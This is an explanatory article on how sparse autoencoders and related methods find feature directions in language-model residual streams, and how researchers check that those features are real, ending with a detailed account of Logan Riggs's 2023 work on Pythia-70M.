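# Finding strong features in the residual stream of language models and checking that they are real

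## The residual stream, its features and what makes one strong

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Most current language models are transformers, and a transformer keeps its intermediate results in long lists of numbers called the residual stream. Training, rather than a programmer, determines what these numbers represent, so researchers have to work it out afterwards.

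Researchers can look for directions in the residual stream that respond to a single recognisable thing, such as German text or a surname. Some train a second network to rebuild the stream from a few such directions at a time. Others search for the directions directly, using statistics or labelled examples. Both methods can return directions the model doesn't use, so much of the work is checking whether the model uses a direction that looks meaningful.

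### Tokens, layers and a running sum

A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It converts each token into a vector, the embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described what happens next in terms of addition. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP block (a multilayer perceptron, which is a small network of its own) works on one token at a time. Neither block replaces the vector x that it receives. It computes an output and adds it:

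h = x + attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x′ = h + MLP(h)

At any depth, the vector for a token is the sum of its embedding and everything the blocks so far have added. This running sum is the residual stream, and its value at one token and one layer is an activation vector. The stream does no computing itself. Each block "reads" from it by multiplying a rescaled copy by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding, and whatever a block adds stays unless a later block subtracts it. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

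The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, far fewer than the number of neuron outputs it has to carry. Elhage and colleagues note that a single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway up a fifty-layer model, the layers below have produced about a hundred neuron outputs for each dimension of the stream.

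### Features as directions

A feature, in this literature, is a property of the text that the model is supposed to represent, and the linear representation hypothesis is a claim about how. It holds that an activation vector is approximately a weighted sum of fixed directions, one for each feature:

x ≈ c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₙdₙ

Here each dᵢ is a unit vector giving the direction of feature i, and the coefficient cᵢ measures how much of that feature is present at the token. Most coefficients are zero at any given token, since most of what a model knows is irrelevant to, say, a sentence about tennis. The features themselves can be complicated functions of the input. For example, whether a passage is in German depends on its letters in a complicated way. As Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) stress in *Toy Models of Superposition*, only the last step, from the features to the vector, has to be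 linear. The hypothesis also doesn't have to cover every feature, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites work on features whose geometry is more complicated than a single direction.

The number of features n can exceed the number of dimensions. The residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small model with open weights, has 512 dimensions, so at most 512 directions in it can be at right angles to one another. Thousands can be nearly at right angles, however. In superposition, a network uses these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than it has dimensions.

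Superposition causes interference between features. If a 512-dimensional stream holds 4,096 features with random directions, two of those directions typically have a cosine of about 0.044 (one over the square root of 512), which puts them two and a half degrees off a right angle. Careful arrangement would barely improve on this. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), includes a bound that implies the root-mean-square overlap among the 4,096 directions cannot fall below 0.041. When 20 features are active with a coefficient of 1 each, projecting the vector onto an inactive feature's direction should give 0. Instead, each active feature adds about 0.044 with a random sign, and the 20 together contribute roughly 0.2, which is still easy to distinguish from 1. With 500 active features, the interference grows to about 1, and the reading no longer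 separates active features from inactive ones. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove the general version in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. If at most k features are active and every pair of directions overlaps by less than ε/k, the total leak stays below ε. A set of n random directions meets this condition once the stream has on the order of k² log n dimensions, so for a fixed k the number of features can grow exponentially with the size of the stream. They also show that linear methods of reading features can't work with much fewer than k² dimensions, whereas nonlinear methods need a number that grows only in proportion to k. They distinguish the direction along which a model stores a feature from the direction that reads it best, since the two can differ. For a clean reading, a feature's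 reading direction has to be nearly perpendicular to the storage directions of the other features, but the storage directions may overlap a good deal among themselves.

The proof that this room exists doesn't show that training uses it. The evidence that training does use it comes from very small networks. In the toy-model study, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored more of them, even though they interfered with each other. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far this carries over to real models.

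### Why a single coordinate need not mean anything

Pythia's stream has more features than its 512 numbers, so each feature can't have a number to itself. There is reason to doubt that even a handful of features do. Suppose a model stores two features along the first two coordinates, and someone rotates that plane by 45 degrees. Each coordinate now responds to both features, although the features are still at right angles and no information is lost. If every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it is rotated to match, the model's output does not change. The architecture therefore doesn't favour any set of axes, and researchers say that the stream has no privileged basis. Neurons inside an MLP block are different, because the block applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so a rotation would change the result.

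Trained models depart somewhat from this picture. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, a report from the AI company Anthropic, investigates why some coordinates have special significance in practice. It tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that normalises its updates to the model's weights one coordinate at a time. The report rules out two other explanations, layer normalisation and the limited precision of computer arithmetic. A few coordinates also take on extreme values, called massive activations, at a few tokens, often the first.

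The special coordinates are still not meaningful ones. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) found that the coordinate that best represents apostrophes carries different information at different levels of activation (*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*). Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and found no strong correlation between their feature directions and any coordinate of the stream (*Scaling Monosemanticity*). Anyone looking for features therefore has to search among infinitely many directions.

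### Three senses of "strong"

*Really Strong Features Found in Residual Stream*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, made "strong" a word for such directions. Its author mainly meant that removing a direction had a strong and intuitive effect on the model's predictions. In the comments he also mentioned features that are frequent in the data and features that matter for reconstruction. These are three separate quantities, and a feature can be strong in any of them.

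1. Its coefficient is large when it is active. Such comparisons need directions of equal length, since halving a direction and doubling its coefficient leaves the activation vector as it was.
2. It accounts for a large share of the reconstruction, that is, of the variation in activation vectors across many tokens. Frequency counts here as well as size.
3. It has a large effect on the output. Researchers measure this by ablation, which means removing the feature's contribution and seeing how the predictions change, or by steering, which means adding more of the direction.

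An invented example shows how a feature can be strong by one measure and weak by another. Suppose a model's activation vectors have a total variance of 100. One feature marks Welsh text. Its coefficient is 20 on one token in ten thousand and zero elsewhere, so it contributes a variance of about 0.04, or 0.04% of the total. A second feature tracks how far into the document a token is, with a coefficient spread evenly between 0 and 6. It contributes a variance of 3, or 3% of the total, which is 75 times as much. But suppose no later layer uses the position feature, so removing it changes nothing, while removing the Welsh feature in the middle of a Welsh sentence makes the model predict English instead. The Welsh feature is then stronger by maximum coefficient and by effect on predictions, even though it contributes far less to the reconstruction. Its effect would also look negligible if averaged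 over a whole corpus, because the feature is so rarely active.

Real models show both kinds of gap. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They had trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds activation vectors from a few active units, and they ablated each active unit in turn to measure how much less the model favored "Sacramento" over "Albany". Only three of the ten most active units were among the ten with the largest effect. The unit for the Los Angeles Lakers had one of the five largest effects but ranked 70th by activation, and the unit for California ranked 97th. When they asked for the rival of Bryant's team instead, the California unit had little effect, so a feature's strength in this sense depends on the prompt. They call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other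 prompts the units with the largest effects merely reflected the input or the output.

Squared reconstruction error rewards a dictionary for capturing whatever varies most, which may have little effect on the model's output. Shi and colleagues give an example from work by Braun and colleagues. An ordinary sparse autoencoder used 593 of its units on the neighbourhood of one high-variance direction, while a version also trained to preserve the model's output used two. Replacing the value along that direction with values from other inputs, at every token after the first, barely changed the output.

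### Artefacts

A direction can also be large, tidy and easy to name without reflecting anything in the model. An artefact is a direction that owes its existence or its apparent meaning to the search method or the data rather than to the model. It can arise in at least four ways:

- The search objective creates it, because a method that has to describe every vector with a few directions will produce such directions even where the vectors have no such structure.
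- Regularities in the text create it, because words already cluster by topic, language and format before any model processes them.
- Selection creates it, because among thousands of directions some will match a neat set of excerpts by luck, and those are the ones that people show.
- The explainer creates it, because a person or a language model can find a common thread in almost any handful of excerpts.

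These causes can act together. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined autoencoder units that looked like reasoning features because they distinguished reasoning text from other text. When they inserted a few of the tokens associated with each unit into text that contained no reasoning, between 45% and 90% of the candidates became active across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Their mathematical analysis of a simplified case suggests this happens because a sparsity penalty tends to keep stable, simple cues and discard the more varied activity that goes with them. The directions may well be real, in that the model does represent those tokens, but the label "reasoning" is wrong. A wrong label is harder to notice than a direction that is not real.

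*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a scanner and found brain regions that seemed to predict emotion. The paper repeats the exercise on BERT, an older language model, with random weights, and finds that some directions in its activations correlate with whether a film review is positive. A standard correction for the number of comparisons removes this result, but the paper also collects cases in which the effect is well above chance and still no larger than a random network would give.

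### No list to check against

All this matters more because there is no known set of correct features to check against. In their toy-model study, Elhage and colleagues had to use synthetic data because, in their words, "we don't have any ground truth for features". Templeton and colleagues also had no gold standard for judging a dictionary, so they used the training loss as a proxy.

A mathematical result gives some hope that there is a single true set of features to find. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove that if activation vectors are sparse sums of well-separated directions, and the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, then the underlying set is unique in a strong sense. Any smaller set that describes the vectors exactly must use at least twice as many directions for some inputs. But the theorem assumes the linear representation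 hypothesis rather than proving it, and the number of true features remains unknown.

Researchers have to infer a feature's reliability from tests, and each test addresses a narrower claim than "this feature is real". Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim, from showing that the vector contains some information, through recovering the right direction, to predicting how the model will behave under changes the account was not fitted to. Evidence for one level does not necessarily support another. In their smallest example, two rare features share a single dimension and point in opposite directions. A simple nonlinear probe recovers both almost perfectly, but the best linear probe captures half of the variance of each, so a linear probe's poor performance does not show that a feature is absent. Good performance does not show that the model uses what the probe found. Reading the texts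 that activate a direction can expose a wrong label but does not show what effects the direction has. Intervening on the direction shows its effects but may not show that it is one of the model's own units. Random controls, synthetic data with known features and repeated training each check this last point in a different way. A direction is more trustworthy if it passes tests that would fail for different reasons.

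## How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

Many of the directions researchers test come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a neural network with a single hidden layer, trained separately from the language model. Training adjusts its set of directions, called the dictionary, until the SAE can reconstruct residual stream activations well using only a few of them at a time. Researchers don't label any text or name features in advance.

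### The training loop

Cunningham and colleagues trained some of the first SAEs on residual streams, mainly those of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M.

1. Run the language model over a large collection of text and save its activation vectors at one layer. They used between 5 and 50 million vectors.

2. Encode each vector x. Multiply it by a matrix M, add a bias b, and replace negative results with zero, which is what the function ReLU does:

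   c = ReLU(Mx + b)

Each row of M is a unit vector, so each entry of Mx is the projection of x onto one direction. The result c holds one coefficient for each latent, and a latent is active if its coefficient is above zero.

3. Decode. Multiply each direction by its coefficient and add up the results:

   x̂ = Mᵀc = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + cₙfₙ

   Here fᵢ is row i of M.

4. Compute the loss, which is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty:

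   L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

   The last term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the coefficients times a constant α that the researcher chooses.

5. Change M and b slightly so that the loss falls, and repeat with the next batch of vectors.

A run took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

Without the penalty, the autoencoder could reproduce every vector perfectly and still be useless. For Pythia-70M's 512-dimensional stream, a dictionary of 1,024 latents could do this by giving each coordinate one latent for its positive values and one for its negative values. About 512 latents would then be active at every token, and none would correspond to anything recognisable. The penalty discourages this solution. The rows of M also need a fixed length, because otherwise the network could lower the penalty by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the directions, with no gain in sparsity.

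This version has tied weights, meaning that the same matrix encodes and decodes. Cunningham and colleagues expected the direction that detects a feature to be much the same as the direction that defines it, and tying also halves the memory needed. But since a feature's reading and storage directions can differ, the form that became standard has two matrices. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, wrote it as

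c = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d c + b_d

The rows of Wₑ detect features. Each column of W_d is a decoder direction, which one latent adds to the reconstruction. The bias b_d removes an offset common to all vectors before encoding and restores it afterwards. Bricken and colleagues applied these equations to the MLP neurons of a one-layer model, but the equations work equally well for the residual stream.

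### Shrinkage, and why strong features win

The L1 penalty charges for the size of a coefficient as well as for its presence, and this biases the result. Suppose an activation vector consists of a single feature with a coefficient of 5, and the dictionary already contains exactly the right direction. The SAE has to choose the coefficient c that minimises

(5 − c)² + αc

Setting the derivative to zero gives c = 5 − α/2. With α = 1, the best coefficient is 4.5, although 5 would reconstruct the vector perfectly. Every coefficient shrinks by the same 0.5, so a feature with a true coefficient below 0.5 gets a coefficient of zero.

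Researchers call this shrinkage or feature suppression. Wright and Sharkey derive the general formula in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (2024). In their formula, the lost amount is the penalty constant times half the number of dimensions. The calculation above gives the same result if the loss averages the squared error over the coordinates. For their SAEs on Pythia-70M, with a constant of 0.002 and 512 dimensions, the lost amount is about 0.51. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues also measured the effect in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). They kept each trained SAE's decoder and choice of active latents fixed and searched for the coefficients that gave the best reconstruction. For SAEs with an L1 penalty, these coefficients were larger on average than the SAEs' own.

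The same arithmetic shows which features get a latent. Leaving out a feature with coefficient g adds g² to the loss as reconstruction error. Including it instead adds the penalty and a small error from shrinkage, for a net reduction in loss of (g − α/2)². With α = 1, including a feature with a coefficient of 5 reduces the loss by 20.25, while including one with a coefficient of 1 reduces it by 0.25, so a coefficient five times as large gives 81 times the reduction. Since the dictionary has a limited number of latents, features with large coefficients get them first.

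Frequency matters too, because training averages the loss over all tokens. If the feature with coefficient 5 occurs on one token in 10,000, it lowers the average loss by about 0.0020. A feature with coefficient 1 that occurs on one token in 100 lowers it slightly more, by 0.0025. This calculation ignores interference between features, but in general an SAE favours features that have large coefficients or account for a large share of the reconstruction, whatever their effect on the output.

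### Dictionary size, L0, explained variance and dead latents

Dictionary size is the number of latents. It ranged from 512 to 131,072 in the experiments of Bricken and colleagues, and later reached the millions. L0 is the average number of latents active per token. Explained variance compares the reconstruction with the crudest possible guess:

explained variance = 1 − (mean squared error of the SAE) / (mean squared error of always guessing the average vector)

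Many papers report the complement, the fraction of variance unexplained.

Raising α lowers L0 but also lowers explained variance. Cunningham and colleagues found that the curve between the two is smooth, with no bend to mark a natural number of active latents, and took this as some evidence that there is no single correct decomposition. A larger dictionary improves the trade-off. *Llama Scope*, an open set of SAEs from 2024, includes dictionaries of 32,000 and 128,000 latents for Llama-3.1-8B. For one layer, the smaller dictionary leaves 40% of the variance unexplained and the larger leaves 33%, according to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

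A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations better without finding better features. Gao and colleagues give the extreme example of an infinitely large dictionary with one active latent per token. It could have a separate latent for every possible vector, which would make reconstruction perfect but reveal no structure.

Explained variance is also a poor measure of how well the language model works when reconstructions replace its own activations. When Cunningham and colleagues made this replacement at layer 2 of Pythia-70M, the model's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain its predictions are, rose from 25 to 40. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on Qwen3-1.7B, allowing 160 active latents instead of 80 hardly changed explained variance but generally brought the model's predictions closer to those it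 makes with its own activations.

A latent is dead if it has stopped activating, which Gao and colleagues define as not activating for 10 million tokens. Under ReLU, training doesn't adjust a latent whose coefficient is zero on every input, so it tends to stay dead. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in Gao and colleagues' SAEs died. To reduce this, they initialized the encoder as a copy of the decoder and added a second, small loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead latents to match vectors that the SAE was reconstructing badly.

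### Choosing the active latents

ReLU causes a second problem when directions overlap. Suppose two feature directions have a cosine similarity of 0.2, and a token has the first feature with a coefficient of 5 but lacks the second. Projecting the vector onto the two directions gives 5 and 1, so the second latent activates by mistake. Lowering both biases by 1 prevents this but also reduces the first coefficient to 4. With ReLU, the SAE therefore produces either false activations or coefficients that are too small. The gated SAE of Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues avoids this by computing which latents are active separately from the size of their coefficients, and later variants do the same in simpler ways.

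The TopK SAE of Gao and colleagues keeps the k largest coefficients at each token and sets the rest to zero. It needs no L1 penalty, so it causes no shrinkage, and the researcher sets L0 directly by choosing k. Its drawback is that every token gets the same number of latents, regardless of how much information its vector carries.

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxed TopK's limit of k latents per token. For a batch of n tokens, BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest coefficients across the whole batch. Some tokens then used a single latent and others more than 80. Many of the single-latent cases were the marker that opens each text, which carries little information. After training, the SAE switches to one fixed threshold for all latents so that a token's coefficients don't depend on the other texts in its batch. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than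 TopK in both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B.

JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, set a coefficient to zero if it falls below the threshold and leave it unchanged otherwise. In the example of the overlapping directions, thresholds of 2 would give the correct coefficients, 5 and 0. Their loss penalises the number of active latents instead of the sum of the coefficients:

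L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖c‖₀

The thresholds need a special training method because a tiny change to a threshold usually changes nothing for a given token, so the loss for that token has no slope. The average loss over many tokens does have a slope, because a few coefficients always lie close to the threshold. The method estimates the slope from those coefficients by comparing how much switching them off would reduce the penalty with how much it would increase the reconstruction error. The disadvantage is that reaching a particular L0 can take several training runs, because L0 depends on λ indirectly.

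The invented example below shows how the rules differ. It gives the values of four latents on two tokens before any rule applies. The JumpReLU thresholds for the four latents are 1, 1, 4.5 and 0.2.

| Rule | First token: 6, 5, 4, 0.3 | Second token: 3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 6, 5, 4, 0.3 | 3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 6, 5, 0, 0 | 3, 0.4, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 | 6, 5, 4, 0 | 3, 0, 0, 0 |
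| JumpReLU | 6, 5, 0, 0.3 | 3, 0, 0, 0 |

Only JumpReLU can keep a weak latent while dropping a stronger one at the same token. But sparse autoencoders are still biased toward strong features without the L1 penalty. Including an isolated feature lowers JumpReLU's loss only if g² exceeds λ, and TopK and BatchTopK discard the smallest coefficients.

### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs address a problem with general features in large dictionaries. An SAE could represent a comma with two latents, one for punctuation and one for commas. A single latent that combines both directions needs one fewer active latent, so pressure for sparsity favours it. As the dictionary grows, the general punctuation latent may split into specific ones, or it may remain but fail to activate on cases that specific latents cover, which is called absorption.

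Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, order the latents and choose a series of increasing sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors from using only the first m₁ latents, then only the first m₂, and so on:

L = ‖x − x̂(m₁)‖² + ‖x − x̂(m₂)‖² + … + ‖x − x̂(mₙ)‖²

If the comma latent comes late in the order, the early latents have to reconstruct commas without it, which is easier if a general punctuation latent stays active on commas. The rule for choosing active latents is a separate decision, and the Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma 2 2B used BatchTopK. They showed much less absorption than ordinary SAEs but slightly worse reconstruction. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting doesn't guarantee that another training run will find the same features.

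### The amortisation gap

All these SAEs compute their coefficients with one matrix multiplication and one simple nonlinear rule. Sparse coding, an older method, instead searches for the best coefficients separately for each vector. An SAE's encoder is much faster because it applies one learned procedure to every input, which statisticians call amortised inference. The resulting loss of accuracy is called the amortisation gap.

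The smallest example has three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with a coefficient of 1, projecting the vector onto the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which leaves the correct coefficients of 1, 0 and 0. If the first and second features are both active with a coefficient of 1, the projections are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The encoder then activates the right latents but gives them half the correct values. Doubling its output would fix this case but make the first one wrong. A search for the smallest nonnegative coefficients that reproduce the vector gets both cases right.

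*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that an encoder of this kind cannot recover all the coefficients if there are more features than dimensions and two or more features can be active together. This holds even under conditions where a slower method can recover them.

An SAE can learn the right directions but estimate their coefficients much less accurately. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) generated 768-dimensional vectors from 3,072 known features, with about 60 active at a time. A ReLU SAE learned the directions almost perfectly, with an average cosine of 0.98 to the true ones, but its coefficients had a correlation of only 0.83 with the true values. Keeping the dictionary and optimising the coefficients for each vector raised the correlation to 0.98 and the explained variance from 66%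 to 89%. With 12,288 features, the SAE failed to learn most of the directions, and optimising the coefficients barely helped. A better encoder therefore can't make up for a bad dictionary, although Choi and colleagues argue that poor coefficients during training are one cause of bad dictionaries.

Bricken and colleagues worried that methods stronger than the SAE's weak encoder might recover features that the language model itself can't access, since the model has to read its own activations with simple operations. The SAE's encoder closely resembles one of the model's MLP blocks, so it should be about as powerful. O'Neill and colleagues, however, found that a more powerful encoder gave more interpretable features on GPT-2, though interpretability doesn't show that the model uses them. The weak encoder is easier to defend when the question is which features the model can read. Optimised coefficients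 are more accurate for measuring how much of a known feature a vector contains. In either case, a latent's inactivity at a token is weak evidence that the feature is absent there.

### From GPT-4 to the open suites of 2026

In 2024, Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's residual stream, using 40 billion tokens. Only 7% of the latents were dead. But when they replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, its predictions worsened to about the level of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

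Most researchers no longer need to train their own SAEs, because companies publish them for open-weight models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (December 2025) covers the Gemma 3 models and follows the 2024 suite for Gemma 2. The technical paper by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describes SAEs for every layer of five models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The dictionaries have between 16,000 and about a million latents, with target L0 values from 10 to 150. The SAEs combine JumpReLU with Matryoshka training, and they are penalized for the squared distance from a target L0, so researchers don't have to find the right λ by trial. A further penalty on very frequent latents eliminated all those active on more than 10% of tokens, which partly offsets the advantage that frequent features have.

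In May 2026, the Qwen team at Alibaba released *Qwen-Scope*, a set of TopK SAEs for the residual stream at every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Each SAE has 32,000 to 128,000 latents, of which 50 or 100 are active per token. The team left activation vectors of extreme length out of training. In two of the models, most of these vectors came from the first token of a text. Users have to account for this exclusion. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports an unexplained fraction of 1.02 for one of the Qwen3-8B SAEs when the evaluation includes every token, which is slightly worse than always guessing the average vector.

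In June 2026, He et al., also at Alibaba, described a third suite, for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. It uses JumpReLU, and they promised to release the weights within months.

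## The strong features found in Pythia in 2023

The dictionaries of 2023 were small enough to explore by hand, unlike the suites of 2026, which contain millions of latents. That year Logan Riggs, who later co-authored the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, published two posts about features he had found in Pythia-70M and showed how he had checked them.

### From an MLP layer to the residual stream

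Riggs first trained a sparse autoencoder on the 2,048 neurons of one MLP block. In *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2023), he reported more than 600 latents that each seemed to respond to a single thing, and he expected a better dictionary to find 8,000 to 16,000. In one of his examples, the text "Let u be f(8). Let w", nearly every latent was inactive at the last token. The reconstruction there came mostly from a latent for the letter "w", with a coefficient of 4, and a latent for "Let" followed by a single letter, with a coefficient of 7.

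It was easier to see what activated these latents than what they did. Removing a direction did not always change the model's predictions in a way that made sense. Riggs also found no meaningful words when he compared the most reliable directions with the model's output vocabulary.

Both problems eased when he moved to the residual stream. In *Really Strong Features Found in Residual Stream*, he reported more than 3,000 features and described the effect of removing them as "intuitive & strong". Most of the features stood for a single word or a pair of related ones, such as "not" and "'t", and removing such a feature changed the model's predictions about which word follows which.

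Riggs described the setup in the comments. He took activation vectors after layer 2, which is the third of the model's six layers because the numbering starts at 0. He used texts from Pile-10k, a sample of 10,000 documents from a large public text collection called the Pile, and cut them to 25 tokens, which is too short for features that depend on a whole page. He trained dictionaries with one, two, four and eight times as many directions as the stream has dimensions. His examples came from the one with four times as many, about 2,000 directions, which is too few to contain all 3,000 features.

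He picked out a handful that went beyond single words:

- A German feature was mostly active on tokens that clearly belonged to German words. Riggs put a question mark after the name.
- A Stack Exchange feature responded to the layout of that question-and-answer site, whose pages begin with "Q:" in the Pile. Removing the "Q" greatly reduced the activation.
- A title case feature was active in headings and titles, where most words have a capital letter.
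- A surname feature was active on the first token of a last name. Without the first name before it, a surname still activated the feature, but only about half as strongly.
- A feature he called "[word] and [word]" was active on the word after "and".

The last of these drew the most discussion. One reader pointed out that nothing in a word's own embedding shows that "and" came before it, so the model must have computed this. Another suggested a plainer label, "the previous token is 'and'", and proposed that the feature was one of a family that record the previous token. Riggs mostly agreed, but he had noticed that removing the word before "and" sometimes made a significant difference too, which the plainer label does not explain. The second reader also suspected that the "and" feature had turned up first because "and" is so common, and Riggs agreed that this was likely. He thought that a feature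 for the beginning and end of the first sentence had instead turned up because it matters for reconstruction. That feature seemed to line up with a few coordinates that have unusually large values.

### Inspecting one feature

The earlier post follows one MLP latent, number 52, through the whole inspection. Riggs ran 500,000 tokens through the model, and the ones that activated the latent most were dollar signs in LaTeX, a typesetting language that encloses formulas in dollar signs. In one line the latent had a coefficient of 3.5 at the first dollar sign and 5 at the second, and it was inactive on dollar signs that closed a formula. Top examples like these come from the extreme end of the distribution, so the label they quickly suggest may have nothing to do with the many weaker activations.

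Riggs therefore also sampled examples from every range of activation, one with a coefficient between 1 and 2, another between 2 and 3, and so on. Most were still LaTeX, but the dollar sign in "$ 100 billion tariff" also activated the latent weakly, at 0.14. A few examples from each range can show that a label fits only the strongest activations, but they give little idea of how common the exceptions are. They also cannot reveal LaTeX dollar signs that the latent does not activate on, because every sampled token activates it.

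Cunningham and colleagues made this check more complete for a latent that responds to apostrophes. They counted every token that activated it, at every strength. Apostrophes made up most of the activations, especially the strong ones, and the weaker ones included other punctuation. This method works only when a latent is active on a small set of tokens. The label "apostrophes" was still incomplete, because the latent didn't cover all of them. Two other latents were active on apostrophes in other contexts, one in words like "I'll" and the other in words like "don't".

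To test whether his latent separated mathematics from money, Riggs wrote his own examples. Adding the word "sold" sharply reduced the activation. He then put each token in the model's vocabulary, one at a time, before the phrase "for all $". Only 97 tokens lowered the activation, and the ones that lowered it most were related to money. This is a stronger test than reading excerpts because it could have contradicted the hypothesis. When he fed the model single tokens with no context, however, only the most activating one matched the label. Riggs suspected that such inputs were too unlike ordinary text to be informative.

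Next, Riggs removed the tokens of a text one at a time, ran the model again and recorded how the coefficient at the last position changed. Removing an earlier ")$" reduced the coefficient at the final dollar sign from 5 to 3.5, and removing words such as "where" and "let" had a similar effect. No removal raised it by more than 0.08. A drop like this shows that the feature depends on context and can't be read off the current token's embedding. If removing a token causes no drop, the feature may still depend on that token. For example, when either of two earlier words is enough to activate a feature, removing one of them changes nothing, and Riggs noted that his method would miss such cases. Deleting a token also creates a new text, so when he deleted the first word of a sentence, the second word became the first.

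All these steps concern what activates a latent. To find out what it does, Riggs subtracted its contribution from the activation vector:

x′ = x − c·d

Here d is the decoder direction and c is its coefficient at that token. He then compared the probability of the actual next token before and after the subtraction. For the dollar-sign latent, only the probabilities of tokens related to LaTeX changed, some rising and some falling. The text before the first dollar sign was unaffected, but this is no evidence for the label, since c is zero there and nothing is subtracted. He also looked for the tokens in the vocabulary whose scores changed most, but the list made no sense.

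The title case feature in the residual stream gave a clearer result. Removing it lowered the log-probability of " Of" by 4. In natural logarithms, that divides the probability by about 55, so 55% would fall to 1%. This effect is expected, because "Of" with a capital is rare outside titles. Cunningham and colleagues found something similar for their apostrophe feature. Removing it mainly lowered the score of "s", which usually follows "let'" or "Dave'".

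These effects do not show that the dictionary has found the right unit. A direction halfway between two features would also have an effect, and a random direction might too if the change is large enough. To judge whether one direction's effect is unusual, we need to compare it with the effects of other directions. Riggs had not yet done this, as he wrote at the top of his post: "I still need to do due diligence & compare to baselines".

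His one check on the search was to train two dictionaries separately and find, for each direction in one, the highest cosine similarity with any direction in the other. For the dollar-sign latent this maximum was about 0.99. He reasoned that "there are many ways to be wrong & only one way to be right". He then spent about two minutes on each of the 70 latents with the highest similarity. Those with low similarity tended to respond to several unrelated things, and most were dead or nearly so, with fewer than ten activations. But in a later update, with dictionaries trained on more data, he reported meaningful features that appeared in only one of the two dictionaries, so low similarity is weak evidence against a feature.

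High agreement between two dictionaries doesn't prove that their features are real. If both had merely copied the MLP neurons, one latent per neuron, they would match perfectly. Riggs had trained a dictionary that seemed to have done this, and most of its latents correlated with only one neuron. The dollar-sign latent appeared to draw on between 3 and 80 neurons, depending on the threshold, so it was at least more than a copy of one neuron. Two dictionaries can also share an error because they were trained on the same data with the same method. Researchers now study how often features recur across training runs.

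### The logit lens

The remaining step in Riggs's inspection was to translate a direction into words. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed the method, called the logit lens, in *interpreting GPT* (2020). The logit lens applies the model's final matrix W, which produces the token scores (logits), to the normalised vector h from an earlier layer:

scores = W · normalise(h)

The result is the prediction the model would make if all later layers added nothing. In GPT-2, these intermediate predictions often made sense. For example, after "model with 175", the middle layers favoured "million", and the final prediction, a comma, appeared only in later layers. The method can work because each layer adds to the stream rather than replacing it, so the layers tend to use the same directions. Nostalgebraist called it a lens because it shows only part of the information in a vector.

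Researchers multiply W by a feature's decoder direction d and list the tokens with the highest scores. Riggs's surname feature raised "Jr" and "Sr", along with "hoff" and "worth", which complete many surnames. The "and" feature raised "alike" and "respectively", both common after a pair of words joined by "and". The same procedure gave nothing recognisable for the dollar-sign latent in the MLP layer. A direction among MLP neurons is one step further from the output, since the block's output matrix must first map it into the residual stream.

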